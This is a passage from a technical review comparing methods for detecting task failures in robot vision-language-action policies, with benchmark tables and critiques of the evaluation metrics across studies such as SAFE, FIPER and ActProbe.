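where eₜ is the current embedding and d is the Mahalanobis distance, the average Euclidean or cosine distance to the nearest stored neighbours, or the PCA-kmeans distance. An unfamiliar embedding that is equally far from both sets scores zero, so unfamiliarity alone no longer triggers an alarm. They changed RND and logpZO in the same way, training one model on successes and another on failures and subtracting. None of these results therefore shows how well a success-only distance or density works on a VLA.

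Their own probes take the hidden states of the VLA's last layer, just before it turns them into tokens or, in π₀, into a velocity. SAFE-MLP passes each embedding through a two-layer network g, squashes the output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid σ, and adds up the outputs so far:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

At every step, training pushes sₜ towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The output for the first step is part of every later total, so the loss gives the earliest steps the most weight. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict a value between 0 and 1. Its training target at every step is the rollout's final outcome. Each probe trains in less than a minute.

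The probes are based on the premise that failures in different tasks produce similar embeddings in the policy. When Gu and colleagues projected the embeddings of π₀-FAST on LIBERO-10 to two dimensions, failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region. With OpenVLA, failing rollouts formed many small clusters, and on the Franka arm, successes and failures were not visibly separate.

### Results by model

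The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, in percent, where 50 is chance level. The means cover π₀-FAST and π₀ on LIBERO-10 and the π₀ reproduction on SimplerEnv.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀ reproduction, SimplerEnv | Mean of these three | π₀-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability, maximum | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | – | 48.6 |
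| Token log-probability, average | 51.6 | 58.0 | – | – | – | 47.3 |
| Token entropy, maximum | 53.1 | 63.0 | – | – | – | 53.5 |
| Token entropy, average | 50.0 | 58.6 | – | – | – | 46.1 |
| Total variance | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 72.5 | – |
| Gripper variance | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 73.0 | – |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 75.4 | – |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 | – |
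| STAC-Single | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 | 70.3 | 53.9 |
| Euclidean neighbours | 55.2 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 60.3 |
| Cosine neighbours | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 75.4 | 59.5 |
| RND | 46.9 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 45.8 |
| logpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 52.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 78.6 | 58.7 |
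| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 79.5 | 64.2 |

On OpenVLA, the token scores range from 44 to 54 when seen tasks are included. The probes did best there, and the variance of sampled actions worked to some extent. On π₀-FAST, STAC narrowly beat cosine distance and SAFE-LSTM. Gu and colleagues observed that this policy mostly failed by producing unstable actions until the arm moved out of the camera's view, which is behaviour STAC should detect. On π₀, gripper variance did best and STAC did slightly worse than guessing.

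Total variance and gripper variance perform almost identically, differing by less than 1.4 points on every benchmark, while translation variance reached only 54.7 on unseen π₀ tasks. Gripper commands probably vary so much between open and closed that they dominate the total. The winning score on π₀ therefore mostly measures the policy's uncertainty about whether to open or close the gripper.

### How far the averages can be trusted

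The averages Gu and colleagues published do not all cover the same benchmarks. Cosine distance averages 73.9 over four benchmarks, STAC-Single 73.7 over three, and the token scores 54 to 62 over two. The consistency scores could not be run on OpenVLA, so their averages exclude a benchmark on which most other scores did badly. Without OpenVLA, the average for cluster entropy rises from 69.4 to 75.4.

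On the three shared benchmarks, SAFE-MLP still leads, but the best competitor is now logpZO, 2.5 points behind. Cluster entropy, the best action-based score, trails SAFE-MLP by 4 points, as does cosine distance. SAFE-MLP's lead also depends on SimplerEnv, where only one task per robot was unseen. On π₀-FAST and π₀ alone, Mahalanobis distance averages about 79 and SAFE-MLP about 77. Gu and colleagues concluded that RND and logpZO overfit to the training tasks. Both did worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones on every simulated benchmark. Their largest drops were on SimplerEnv, where RND fell by 19 points and logpZO by 14, but cosine distance also fell by 19 points there.

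These differences are small compared with the spread between splits. On unseen π₀ tasks, the standard deviation was 12 points for SAFE-MLP and 17 for cosine distance. If failures were spread evenly over the tasks, each of those splits had only about 22 failed rollouts. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the comparison with 21 splits instead of three. SAFE-MLP's score fell from 80.4 to 68.4 on unseen π₀-FAST tasks and rose from 73.3 to 79.8 on π₀. Rankings based on gaps of a few points in the original table are therefore unreliable.

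On the real Franka arm, SAFE-MLP fell from 86.8 on seen tasks to 64.2 on unseen ones, and Euclidean distance fell from 80.4 to 60.3. SAFE-MLP still scored higher, but neither would be a reliable alarm on a new task. Gu and colleagues suspect that the 13 tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common. They did not run the sampling scores on the arm because of the delay, so the only action-based scores tested there were STAC-Single and the token scores. STAC-Single's 38.0 means that successive plans tended to disagree more in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

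### The same families at an alarm threshold

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, set thresholds from successful rollouts and measured balanced accuracy, averaged over target false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent. Their distance and density scores also used failed rollouts. They added π₀.₅, a later model in the π₀ series, on the simulated benchmark VLABench and on two sets of tasks with a real xArm. Balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, in percent, was:

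| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀.₅, VLABench | π₀.₅, real cube tasks | π₀.₅, real kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token score | 52.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Cluster entropy | 57.0 | 73.2 | 52.6 | – | – |
| STAC | 62.4 | 49.0 | 59.1 | – | – |
| Cosine neighbours | 63.9 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| logpZO | 54.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 83.7 |
| SAFE-MLP | 77.5 | 80.1 | 64.1 | 79.7 | 87.8 |
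| Hide-and-Seek | 83.4 | 89.2 | 71.3 | 91.4 | 97.2 |

The STAC result on OpenVLA comes from an adaptation, since there are no overlapping plans to compare. The adaptation compares the actions sampled at neighbouring steps to measure how abruptly the action distribution changes. All four token scores on OpenVLA were between 49 and 53 percent on both seen and unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP scored well above the distances and the action-based scores on four of the five test sets, a clearer lead than in the original study, but cosine distance and logpZO both beat it on VLABench.

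Hide-and-Seek is itself a probe on hidden states. Park and colleagues object that *SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the many normal steps before anything goes wrong. A robot may grasp a carrot perfectly well and then miss the bowl. They train a recurrent network with the loss

max(0, m − maxₜ sₜ(failed) + maxₜ sₜ(successful)),

which only requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin m. A second loss term finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. When they labelled all steps alike but kept everything else the same, balanced accuracy dropped by about 19 points on both OpenVLA and π₀. The choice of training labels thus made more difference than many of the gaps between the two families.

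### Why raw token confidence is a poor failure score

Token probabilities describe how certain the policy is about its next action, not whether the task will succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a two-step example. The first action decides whether the task succeeds, and the policy always gets it right. The second makes no difference, so the policy chooses at random. Its confidence in the second step is 0.5, although it never fails the task. Something similar could happen when a robot moves with an empty hand and it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed.

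A policy can also remain confident while failing. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tracked OpenVLA's average token probability through rollouts on three other LIBERO task sets. The gap in this score between successful and failed rollouts was usually widest about halfway through and closed again near the end. They point out that after an irreversible mistake, a policy may still be certain about its next movement. A monitor could not simply read the score at the halfway point, because it doesn't know in advance how long the rollout will last.

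*Tri-Info* (2026) hypothesizes that when a policy fails, its action entropy either collapses below what the task requires or surges above it. An alarm that triggers only on high entropy would miss every collapse. The OpenVLA results in *SAFE* fit this hypothesis. On seen tasks, average negative log-probability had a ROC-AUC of 44.1 (standard deviation 1.3), so failing rollouts tended to be slightly more confident than successful ones. Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenVLA mostly failed by freezing or shaking in one position. A frozen robot sees nearly the same image at every step and may well repeat the same action with high confidence.

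*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) instead attributes the problem to averaging over time, which lets a long stretch of normal motion hide a short spike in entropy. It proposes averaging over short windows and keeping the highest value. Averaging can't fully explain the weak results in *SAFE*, because Gu and colleagues tried both running totals and single-step values for each token score. Zollo and Zemel even found that averaging all confidence values so far separated failures from successes better than the current value did, although the averages were less accurate estimates of the probability of success.

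### Training on token signals

If the relation between token confidence and failure changes direction or depends on the stage of the task, a fixed threshold cannot capture it, but a network trained on outcomes might. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested this in *INSIGHT* with π₀-FAST on a real arm in a toy kitchen. An expert marked each step where the robot needed help. The researchers then trained a small transformer on four signals per token: entropy, negative log-probability and two uncertainty estimates based on the logits, the raw values from which the policy computes its token probabilities.

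On 160 rollouts under familiar conditions, a threshold on entropy caught 82 percent of the steps that needed help, but only 32 percent of its alarms were correct. The transformer caught 78 percent, and 80 percent of its alarms were correct. Both methods used token probabilities, so the advantage came from learning how the signals vary across tokens. The advantage shrank when objects were unfamiliar or in new places, and the two methods then had similar F1 scores on the expert's labels. F1 combines the share of steps caught with the share of correct alarms. Karli and colleagues did not include a probe on hidden states, so their study does not show whether embedding-based or action-based scores work better.

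Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained a recurrent network f on the token outputs to predict the probability of success, with a method from reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning. *SAFE*'s probes learn to predict the final outcome directly at every step. Here the prediction at each step has to match the prediction one step later, and only the last has to match the outcome y:

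L = Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²,

where the sum runs over all steps before the last, hₜ is the record of token outputs up to step t, and f⁻ is an older copy of the network that keeps training stable. The best ROC-AUC of each group on unseen tasks was:

| Input to the detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, real WidowX | UniVLA, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π₀-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
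| Token outputs, no training | 55.8 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Token outputs, trained network | 72.7 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 83.4 | 57.4 |
| Hidden states, trained probe | 69.5 | 83.2 | 69.7 | 85.9 | 68.4 |

UniVLA is another VLA that generates tokens. In the table, the weak token results from *SAFE* hold up over many more task splits and on two more data sets, but only for scores that need no training. Networks trained on token outputs do about as well as hidden states in simulation, and clearly worse on the real robots. The comparison slightly favours hidden states, because their row takes the best of five probes and the trained token row takes the best of two networks.

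The token network does not always need the new loss to score well. With an ordinary loss, it already reached 72.3 on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, though only 54.4 on UniVLA. On π₀-FAST and UniVLA, the token network takes logits as input, which a language-model-style policy computes from its last hidden state with a single linear layer. A full set of logits may therefore contain much of the information that a hidden-state probe uses, but a commercial service that returns only the probability of the chosen token would not provide it.

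Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the policy instead of adding a detector. He paired moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task at similar fractions of their length, and finetuned OpenVLA with the loss

[max(0, 0.2 − c(successful) + c(failed))]²,

where c is the average probability of the seven chosen tokens. The finetuning therefore rewards the policy for being more confident in rollouts that succeed. Using the confidence of the least certain token both before and after, ROC-AUC rose from 45 to 73 on 100 new starting positions in LIBERO-10. The ten tasks themselves were the same as in training, so this is easier than the unseen-task tests in *SAFE*.

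The finetuned policy's trained average confidence scored 74, compared with 64 for a linear probe on the original policy's hidden states. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −1 to 20 points, so the probe may be just as good. The finetuned policy also succeeded slightly less often than the original, in 55 percent of rollouts on average instead of 58, whereas the probe doesn't change the policy's actions.

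## October 2025: action entropy against observation novelty without failure data

The probes and distances in *SAFE* all used failed rollouts as training data. In October 2025, Römer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich returned to small single-task policies and detectors fitted only on successes. Their study, FIPER, compares three embedding-based scores with three action-based ones. A new action-based score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), had the best average, but a different score did best on each of the five tasks. ACE's lead on the study's main metric also depends on just 20 rollouts of a robot folding a rope.

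### Five tasks and six scores

| Task | What the robot does | What changes in testing | Test rollouts | Success rate, ordinary / changed | Longest rollout, in planning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Pushes two blocks into boxes of the same colour | Block sizes, box positions | 400 | 89% / 57% | 75 |
| Stacking | Puts at least one of three blocks on a target area | Block sizes, target position | 800 | 60% / 36% | 120 |
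| PushT | Pushes a flat T-shaped block onto a target | Shape and size of the block | 300 | 40% / 29% | 38 |
| Pretzel (real) | Folds a rope into a pretzel | Rope position, twist along its axis | 20 | – / 50% | 70 |
| PushChair (real) | Pushes a chair under a table | Starting pose of the chair | 20 | – / 67% | 22 |

The policies for Sorting and Stacking use flow matching, and the other three use diffusion. Römer and colleagues took the PushT and PushChair rollouts from Agia and colleagues, so STAC ran partly on data from the study that introduced it. Calibration used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The 67 percent success rate for PushChair is impossible with 20 rollouts. It would fit 20 successes in 30 rollouts, which could be the ten calibration successes plus ten successful and ten failed test rollouts.

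The embedding-based scores are PCA-kmeans, logpZO and RND-OE, a new version of random network distillation. For logpZO, Römer and colleagues follow the learned flow all the way back from the embedding to noise, whereas Xu and colleagues describe a single step in their appendix. The action-based scores are STAC, ACE and RND-A, which applies random network distillation to the generated action chunks alone. Xu and colleagues did not test this option.

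### Action-chunk entropy

Output variance cannot distinguish a policy that sees two good options from one that has no clear plan. ACE measures instead how many different places the sampled actions would take the robot to. Römer and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Sample B action chunks for the current observation and convert each action into a position of the robot's end-effector.
2. For each step of the chunk, divide the range of the sampled positions along each axis into bins. The bin width is a fixed fraction of the range that the actions cover in the calibration rollouts.
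3. The bins on all axes together form cells. If p_c is the share of samples in cell c, the entropy of that step is −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.
4. Add up the entropies of all H steps in the chunk.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and we measure its sampled positions at one step along one axis. If half the samples are at −10 cm and half at +10 cm, their variance is 100 cm². With four bins of 5 cm, each outer bin holds half the samples, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly from −10 to +10 cm, many of them run into the obstacle. The variance falls to about 33 cm², but all four bins are equally full, so the entropy rises to 2 bits. The evenly spread policy is therefore rated safer than the first if the score is variance, but riskier if it is entropy.

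Once the policy commits to a route and all samples go left, for example, ACE's entropy at each step drops from 1 bit to 0, while STAC rises. But a choice between two good routes still raises the ACE score. Because ACE sums the entropy over the steps, two routes that stay apart for eight steps score 8 bits, although a single yes-or-no choice describes them. An even spread over four bins would score 16 bits. Calibration has to allow for these higher scores, and Römer and colleagues warn that highly varied demonstrations can push the threshold so high that ACE misses failures.

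Treating each step separately keeps the number of samples manageable, since a histogram over whole chunks would need far too many cells. But there can still be too few samples to measure the full range of entropy. Four bins on each of three axes make 64 cells, and an even spread over them has an entropy of 6 bits, but the 32 samples drawn for Sorting and Stacking can give at most 5 bits.

ACE uses the position of the hand but not its orientation or the gripper. Römer and colleagues tried the full pose and saw no improvement. Leaving out the gripper may matter more for other policies, because in *SAFE* the variance of the gripper command was the best score on π₀. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* also computes ACE from positions, but averages over the chunk instead of summing. With chunks of a fixed length, this changes the score's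 scale but not how it ranks rollouts.

### Novelty of the embedding, and the sliding window

RND-OE also measures the error one network makes in copying another, but it uses only the policy's observation embedding, while the RND score of Xu and colleagues also uses the planned actions. Römer and colleagues also tried raw images and found that embeddings worked much better. They explain that the encoder was trained together with the policy, so it has already discarded details that don't matter for the task.

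Römer and colleagues trained RND-OE on the same rollouts they used to set its threshold. A network usually copies its target better on training data than on new data, so the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, are probably too low. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts, and suggest that separating them might reduce false alarms. PCA-kmeans and logpZO have the same problem, but ACE and STAC don't because they involve no model training.

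All scores then go through a sliding window that adds up the last w values:

ηₜ = sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋w₊₁,

where t counts planning steps. At the start of a rollout, the sum covers only the steps so far. A longer window smooths the score more but may delay the alarm. Römer and colleagues tried every w from 1 to 50 with three types of threshold: a constant, a conformal band, and a separate threshold for each step. For each score they kept the combination with the best average result on the test tasks. That makes 150 settings per score, chosen on the rollouts that also produce the reported results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for every score. They did average each result over ten calibration quantiles, from 0.90 to 0.99, to avoid picking one that suited a particular score.

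RND-OE did best with no window (w = 1), and ACE did best with w = 45. No PushT or PushChair rollout lasts 45 planning steps, so on those tasks ACE is a running total from the start. Römer and colleagues object that running totals mostly detect longer rollouts. This applies less to ACE, because its threshold at each step comes from the totals of successful rollouts at that step.

This protection ends once a rollout outlasts the calibration rollouts. From then on, the code released with *FIPER* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) repeats the last threshold by default, while the total can keep growing. But the average ACE alarm came around step 12 on PushT and step 5 on PushChair, probably too early for length to be the main cause. The code and the paper's main text compute the per-step threshold as a quantile, but an appendix describes it as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation,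 so anyone repeating the tests should check which version they are using.

### Timestep-wise accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives a detector full credit for an alarm at the last moment. Römer and colleagues therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which credits each caught failure with one minus its detection time. In the balanced version that they report,

TWA = ½ · [ (1/P) · Σ (1 − tᵢ/T) + TN/N ],

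where the sum runs over the caught failures, tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and T the maximum rollout length. P and N are the numbers of failed and successful rollouts, and TN is the number of successes without an alarm. An alarm a quarter of the way through a failed rollout earns 0.75, and a missed failure earns 0. The idea is that a detector is right about a failed rollout only from the alarm onwards.

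TWA equals balanced accuracy minus half the product of the true positive rate and the average detection time of caught failures. For ACE, this gives 0.74 − ½ × 0.92 × 0.25, or about 0.63.

A detector has a TWA of 0.5 if it never raises an alarm, if it flags every rollout at the first step, or if it identifies every failure perfectly but only at the last step. The best single score in FIPER averages 0.63, so no single score is far above this level. Any early alarm in a rollout that later fails also raises TWA, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

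### Results of the single scores

These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Score | Input | Window | Threshold | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Embedding | 40 | Per step | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | Embedding | 15 | Constant | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| RND-OE | Embedding | 1 | Constant | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
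| RND-A | Actions | 2 | Constant | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| STAC | Actions | 15 | Constant | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| ACE | Actions | 45 | Per step | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

ACE has the highest TWA and balanced accuracy, but the three action-based scores average 0.59 on TWA, the same as the three embedding-based ones. At least with random network distillation, a learned novelty model worked better on embeddings than on actions. RND-OE, which uses embeddings, has a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for RND-A, which uses actions. The two differ mainly in their input. RND-OE was far ahead on Stacking and Pretzel, and the two were within three points of each other on the other tasks.

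ACE caught many more failures than logpZO, but it also flagged 44 percent of successful rollouts, compared with 16 percent for logpZO. Someone who has to check every alarm by hand might prefer logpZO despite its lower average. All six scores exceeded the intended false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent, which Römer and colleagues attribute to the changed scenes.

Some of the differences in timing come from the windows. Römer and colleagues report much earlier alarms for RND-OE than for logpZO. RND-OE can trigger on the first frame, while logpZO adds up 15 steps and compares the sum with a constant threshold, so the sum has to build up before an alarm is likely.

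The TWA of the single scores on each task was:

| Score | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Pretzel | PushChair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.49 | **0.66** | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| logpZO | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 | **0.78** |
| RND-OE | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| RND-A | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| STAC | 0.46 | 0.59 | **0.58** | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| ACE | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 | **0.75** | 0.69 |

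PCA-kmeans was the best single score on Stacking. It was useless on PushChair because it flagged every rollout at the first step. On Pretzel, it raised its alarms almost immediately and caught every failure, but it also flagged 70 percent of the successes, so it was probably reacting to the rope's position rather than to anything the robot did.

ACE also caught every Pretzel failure, on average about nine planning steps into a rollout of up to 70, and left 64 percent of the successes unflagged. Eight of the ten failures followed from a shifted rope and two from a twisted one. A twist becomes visible only when the robot lays down one end of the rope and the rope moves back, so it does not show in the first image. One of the failures on Römer and colleagues' project page is an example.

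ACE's lead in average TWA is fragile because it depends on Pretzel. Without Pretzel, ACE, logpZO and RND-OE all average about 0.60. Pretzel has ten failures and ten successes, so one rollout changes its balanced accuracy by 0.05. The paper's standard deviations, which are zero for ACE, don't reflect this uncertainty because they come from training the detectors with five random seeds, not from collecting new rollouts.

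The evidence for ACE is better on balanced accuracy in simulation, where there are 1,500 test rollouts. ACE averages 0.70, against 0.64 for the runner-up, logpZO. It ties for first on PushT and is within two points of the best score on Sorting and Stacking. It is also the only score that didn't do badly on any simulated task.

STAC caught 9 percent of failures on Sorting, 35 percent on Stacking and 49 percent on PushT. Römer and colleagues attribute the low rates to the many valid ways of doing these tasks, since the STAC score rises whenever the policy settles on one of them. The rates on Sorting and Stacking may also be low because successive chunks overlap by only four actions and STAC had 32 samples per step, instead of the 256 available on PushT.

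Aggregation may explain much of why STAC scored lower on PushT in FIPER than in earlier results. Agia and colleagues reported more than 90 percent balanced accuracy with a full running total, while FIPER reported 71 percent with a 15-step window. On PushChair, where rollouts are short enough for 15 steps to cover most of them, STAC reached 88 percent in FIPER, close to the 85 percent implied by the original counts.

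### A smaller gap but better detection

Römer and colleagues also compared each score's average per-step value in successful and failed rollouts, from both ordinary and changed scenes. The gap between successes and failures was generally smaller for action-based scores, so they inferred that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. Yet ACE detected failures better than any embedding-based score.

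A gap between averages is weak evidence of how well a score detects failures unless the spread of the scores is also known. In this study, PCA-kmeans had a large gap but raised false alarms on three quarters of the successes. The comparison also divides each score by its conformal band, a type of threshold that none of the six single scores used for its final results. Römer and colleagues note that some of the thresholds for ACE were very small, which produced outliers.

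The long window offers another explanation, because a weak signal that persists over many steps can be more useful than a strong one that also appears in successful rollouts. Suppose the entropy at each step is higher in failing rollouts by only a fifth of its standard deviation, so a single step is almost uninformative. Over 45 independent steps, the difference adds up to 9 single-step standard deviations, while the random variation of the sum grows only to √45, or about 6.7, so the gap relative to the noise rises from 0.2 to 1.3. Real steps are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but it would explain why ACE needs a long window.

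### Later tests of the same scores

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, adopted balanced TWA as their main metric and tested larger policies, including VLAs. RND and logpZO beat STAC in all three simulated settings where they ran STAC. With π₀ on LIBERO-10, the TWA was 0.75 for RND, 0.71 for logpZO and 0.49 for STAC. STAC's TWA and detection time imply that it wrongly flagged about 78 percent of successes, whereas in FIPER it raised few false alarms but missed about half the failures. Results were closer on the three real tasks, where STAC matched logpZO on folding cloth and RND on stacking plates. Liu and colleagues did not test ACE on its own, so their results are evidence against plan consistency but not against action entropy.

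*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) re-tested ACE directly on 178 rollouts of a real arm across three tasks. ACE was the best of the existing detectors overall, with a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. PCA-kmeans reached 60 percent, RND 58 and logpZO 56, each in its better variant. The embedding-based scores were at a disadvantage here. The policy keeps a separate token for each point of a 3D scan and has no single observation embedding, so Schneider and colleagues had to build one from the average or maximum of all tokens. They also trained and calibrated the detectors on 12 human demonstrations per task instead of the robot's own successes. When the embedding used the maximum, RND and logpZO flagged every rollout of the task of setting a cup upright.

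The best method again depended on the task. ACE was best on pouring, with 72 percent against 63 for PCA-kmeans. RND was best at picking up and placing an object, with 73 percent against 64 for ACE, and PCA-kmeans was best on the cup task, with 65 percent against 56. Each task had only 12 to 18 successful rollouts, so a single false alarm shifts these figures by three or four points.

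## June 2026: a trained probe on actions against trained probes on hidden states

*SAFE* compared hidden-state probes trained on failed rollouts with action-based scores that had no such training. In June 2026, Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe, a small network that is also trained on failed rollouts but takes two numbers per action chunk as input. In their tests, it detected early failures on unseen tasks better than any hidden-state probe for all four policies. Part of that lead comes from a task description that ActProbe also receives, and one of two later retests by other groups reversed the ranking.

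### Two signals and a small network

Temporal consistency error (TCE) is the mean squared disagreement between successive chunks where they overlap:

TCEₜ = Σ ‖aᵢ(old) − aᵢ(new)‖² / ((H − H′)·D),

where the sum runs over the H − H′ time steps that both chunks cover and D is the number of action dimensions. It is close to STAC-Single. For OpenVLA, which has no overlapping chunks, Huang and colleagues use the squared difference between successive actions, divided by D. That measures how jerky the motion is, which isn't quite the same as a change of plan.

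Action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the length of the current chunk when all its actions form one long vector:

ACMₜ = √(Σ ‖aᵢ‖²),

with the sum over all H actions. Huang and colleagues expect oversized corrections to precede many failures. The measure ignores direction, so carrying a cup to the wrong shelf can look the same as carrying it to the right one.

For every new chunk, the network receives both signals and the elapsed time as a fraction of the timeout. A recurrent layer (an LSTM) with 32 units keeps a memory of earlier chunks, and a small MLP turns that memory and the current inputs into a failure probability. ActProbe encodes the task description with a frozen language model, compresses the result to 16 numbers, and uses them to set the LSTM's initial memory. The detector has about 24,000 parameters and is trained with every step of a failed rollout labeled as a failure.

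Training also lets the network associate low values with failure. When the arm freezes, the policy produces small, nearly identical action chunks, which an alarm triggered only by high disagreement would miss.

STAC worked purely on actions before ActProbe did, although Huang and colleagues call ActProbe the first detector to do so. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had also trained networks on token outputs two months before ActProbe. Unlike those networks, ActProbe needs only the commands, so it also works on flow-matching policies.

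### Measuring early detection

The main metric is ROC-AUC from the first quarter of the rollout, where each rollout's score is the highest it reaches in that quarter. Over whole rollouts, ActProbe reached 99.1 percent on unseen OpenVLA tasks. But LIBERO stops successful rollouts early, so late steps come mostly from failures, and a network with information about elapsed time can use it to predict failure.

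Scoring only the first quarter of a rollout may not entirely remove the effect of rollout length. If the quarter is measured from each rollout's own length, as the wording suggests, a LIBERO-10 failure that runs to the 520-step limit contributes 130 steps, while a success after 260 steps contributes 65. A score that rises with time would be higher for the failure. ActProbe takes time as an input and SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, so both could benefit. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one.

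The other metric, hypervolume, combines accuracy with timing. Each alarm threshold gives an F1 value and an average detection time. Hypervolume is the area covering every combination of the two that at least one threshold matches or beats, bounded by the worst case, an F1 of 0 and a detection time of 1. If one threshold gives an F1 of 0.6 at time 0.3 and another gives 0.8 at time 0.6, the area is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

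A useless detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout can beat that. If half of all rollouts fail, its F1 is 0.67 at time 0, so its hypervolume is also 0.67. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness of F1 in tests of probes on a real arm running π₀. Always guessing failure gave an F1 of 0.73, while the original SAFE probe averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds.

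Huang and colleagues report an average hypervolume gain of 12.7 percent over earlier detectors. They used a constant threshold for ActProbe and a time-varying band for the earlier detectors. The gain may partly reflect this difference in thresholds, so ROC-AUC is a better comparison of the scores themselves.

### A different training target for hidden-state probes

The baselines include two SAFE probes with the temporal-difference target from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, who had used it on hidden states as well as on token outputs. They judge a predictor f by its sequential Brier score, the mean squared gap at step t between the predicted probability of success and the eventual outcome y:

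BS(t) = E[(f(hₜ) − y)²],

where hₜ is everything recorded up to step t. The score is lowest when f(hₜ) equals the true probability of success given hₜ. In reinforcement learning, that quantity is the policy's value function when the only reward is 1 for success, so methods for learning value functions apply.

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup in the same way in five rollouts and misses it in one. Ordinary training labels the reach a failure in that rollout and a success in the other four. Temporal-difference training uses the network's own prediction one step later as the target. Ideally, both methods predict an 80 percent chance of success during the reach. The temporal-difference target is usually less noisy when there are few rollouts, because later predictions already combine several outcomes, but errors in those predictions spread to predictions for earlier steps.

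In Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' own tests, the new target raised the recurrent SAFE probe's ROC-AUC on unseen π₀ tasks from 65.0 to 82.9, but lowered it on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 from 69.0 to 65.1. With the MLP probe, the new target ranked failures on unseen tasks less well than an ordinary cross-entropy loss on all six data sets, as measured by ROC-AUC, but gave more accurate probabilities on five, as measured by the Brier score.

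### Results on four policies

Huang and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π₀ on LIBERO-10, and π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's open VLA GR00T on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They collected up to 50 rollouts per task and held out three tasks on LIBERO-10 and seven on RoboCasa. The table gives first-quarter ROC-AUC in percent, for seen and then unseen tasks. The last column covers five longer tasks, which have no unseen split.

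| Score | Input | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀.₅, RoboCasa | GR00T, RoboCasa | π₀.₅, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours | Hidden states | 72.1 / 42.0 | 68.9 / 57.2 | 56.3 / 44.4 | 65.5 / 70.3 | 71.1 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Hidden states | 75.7 / 55.9 | 78.2 / 59.2 | **74.9** / 73.1 | 70.9 / 61.3 | 80.9 |
| SAFE-MLP | Hidden states | **80.9** / 67.9 | 77.3 / 58.9 | 73.7 / 71.0 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 74.7 |
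| SAFE-LSTM, temporal difference | Hidden states | 67.5 / 57.6 | 79.6 / 62.8 | 73.9 / 62.4 | 74.2 / 65.9 | 76.1 |
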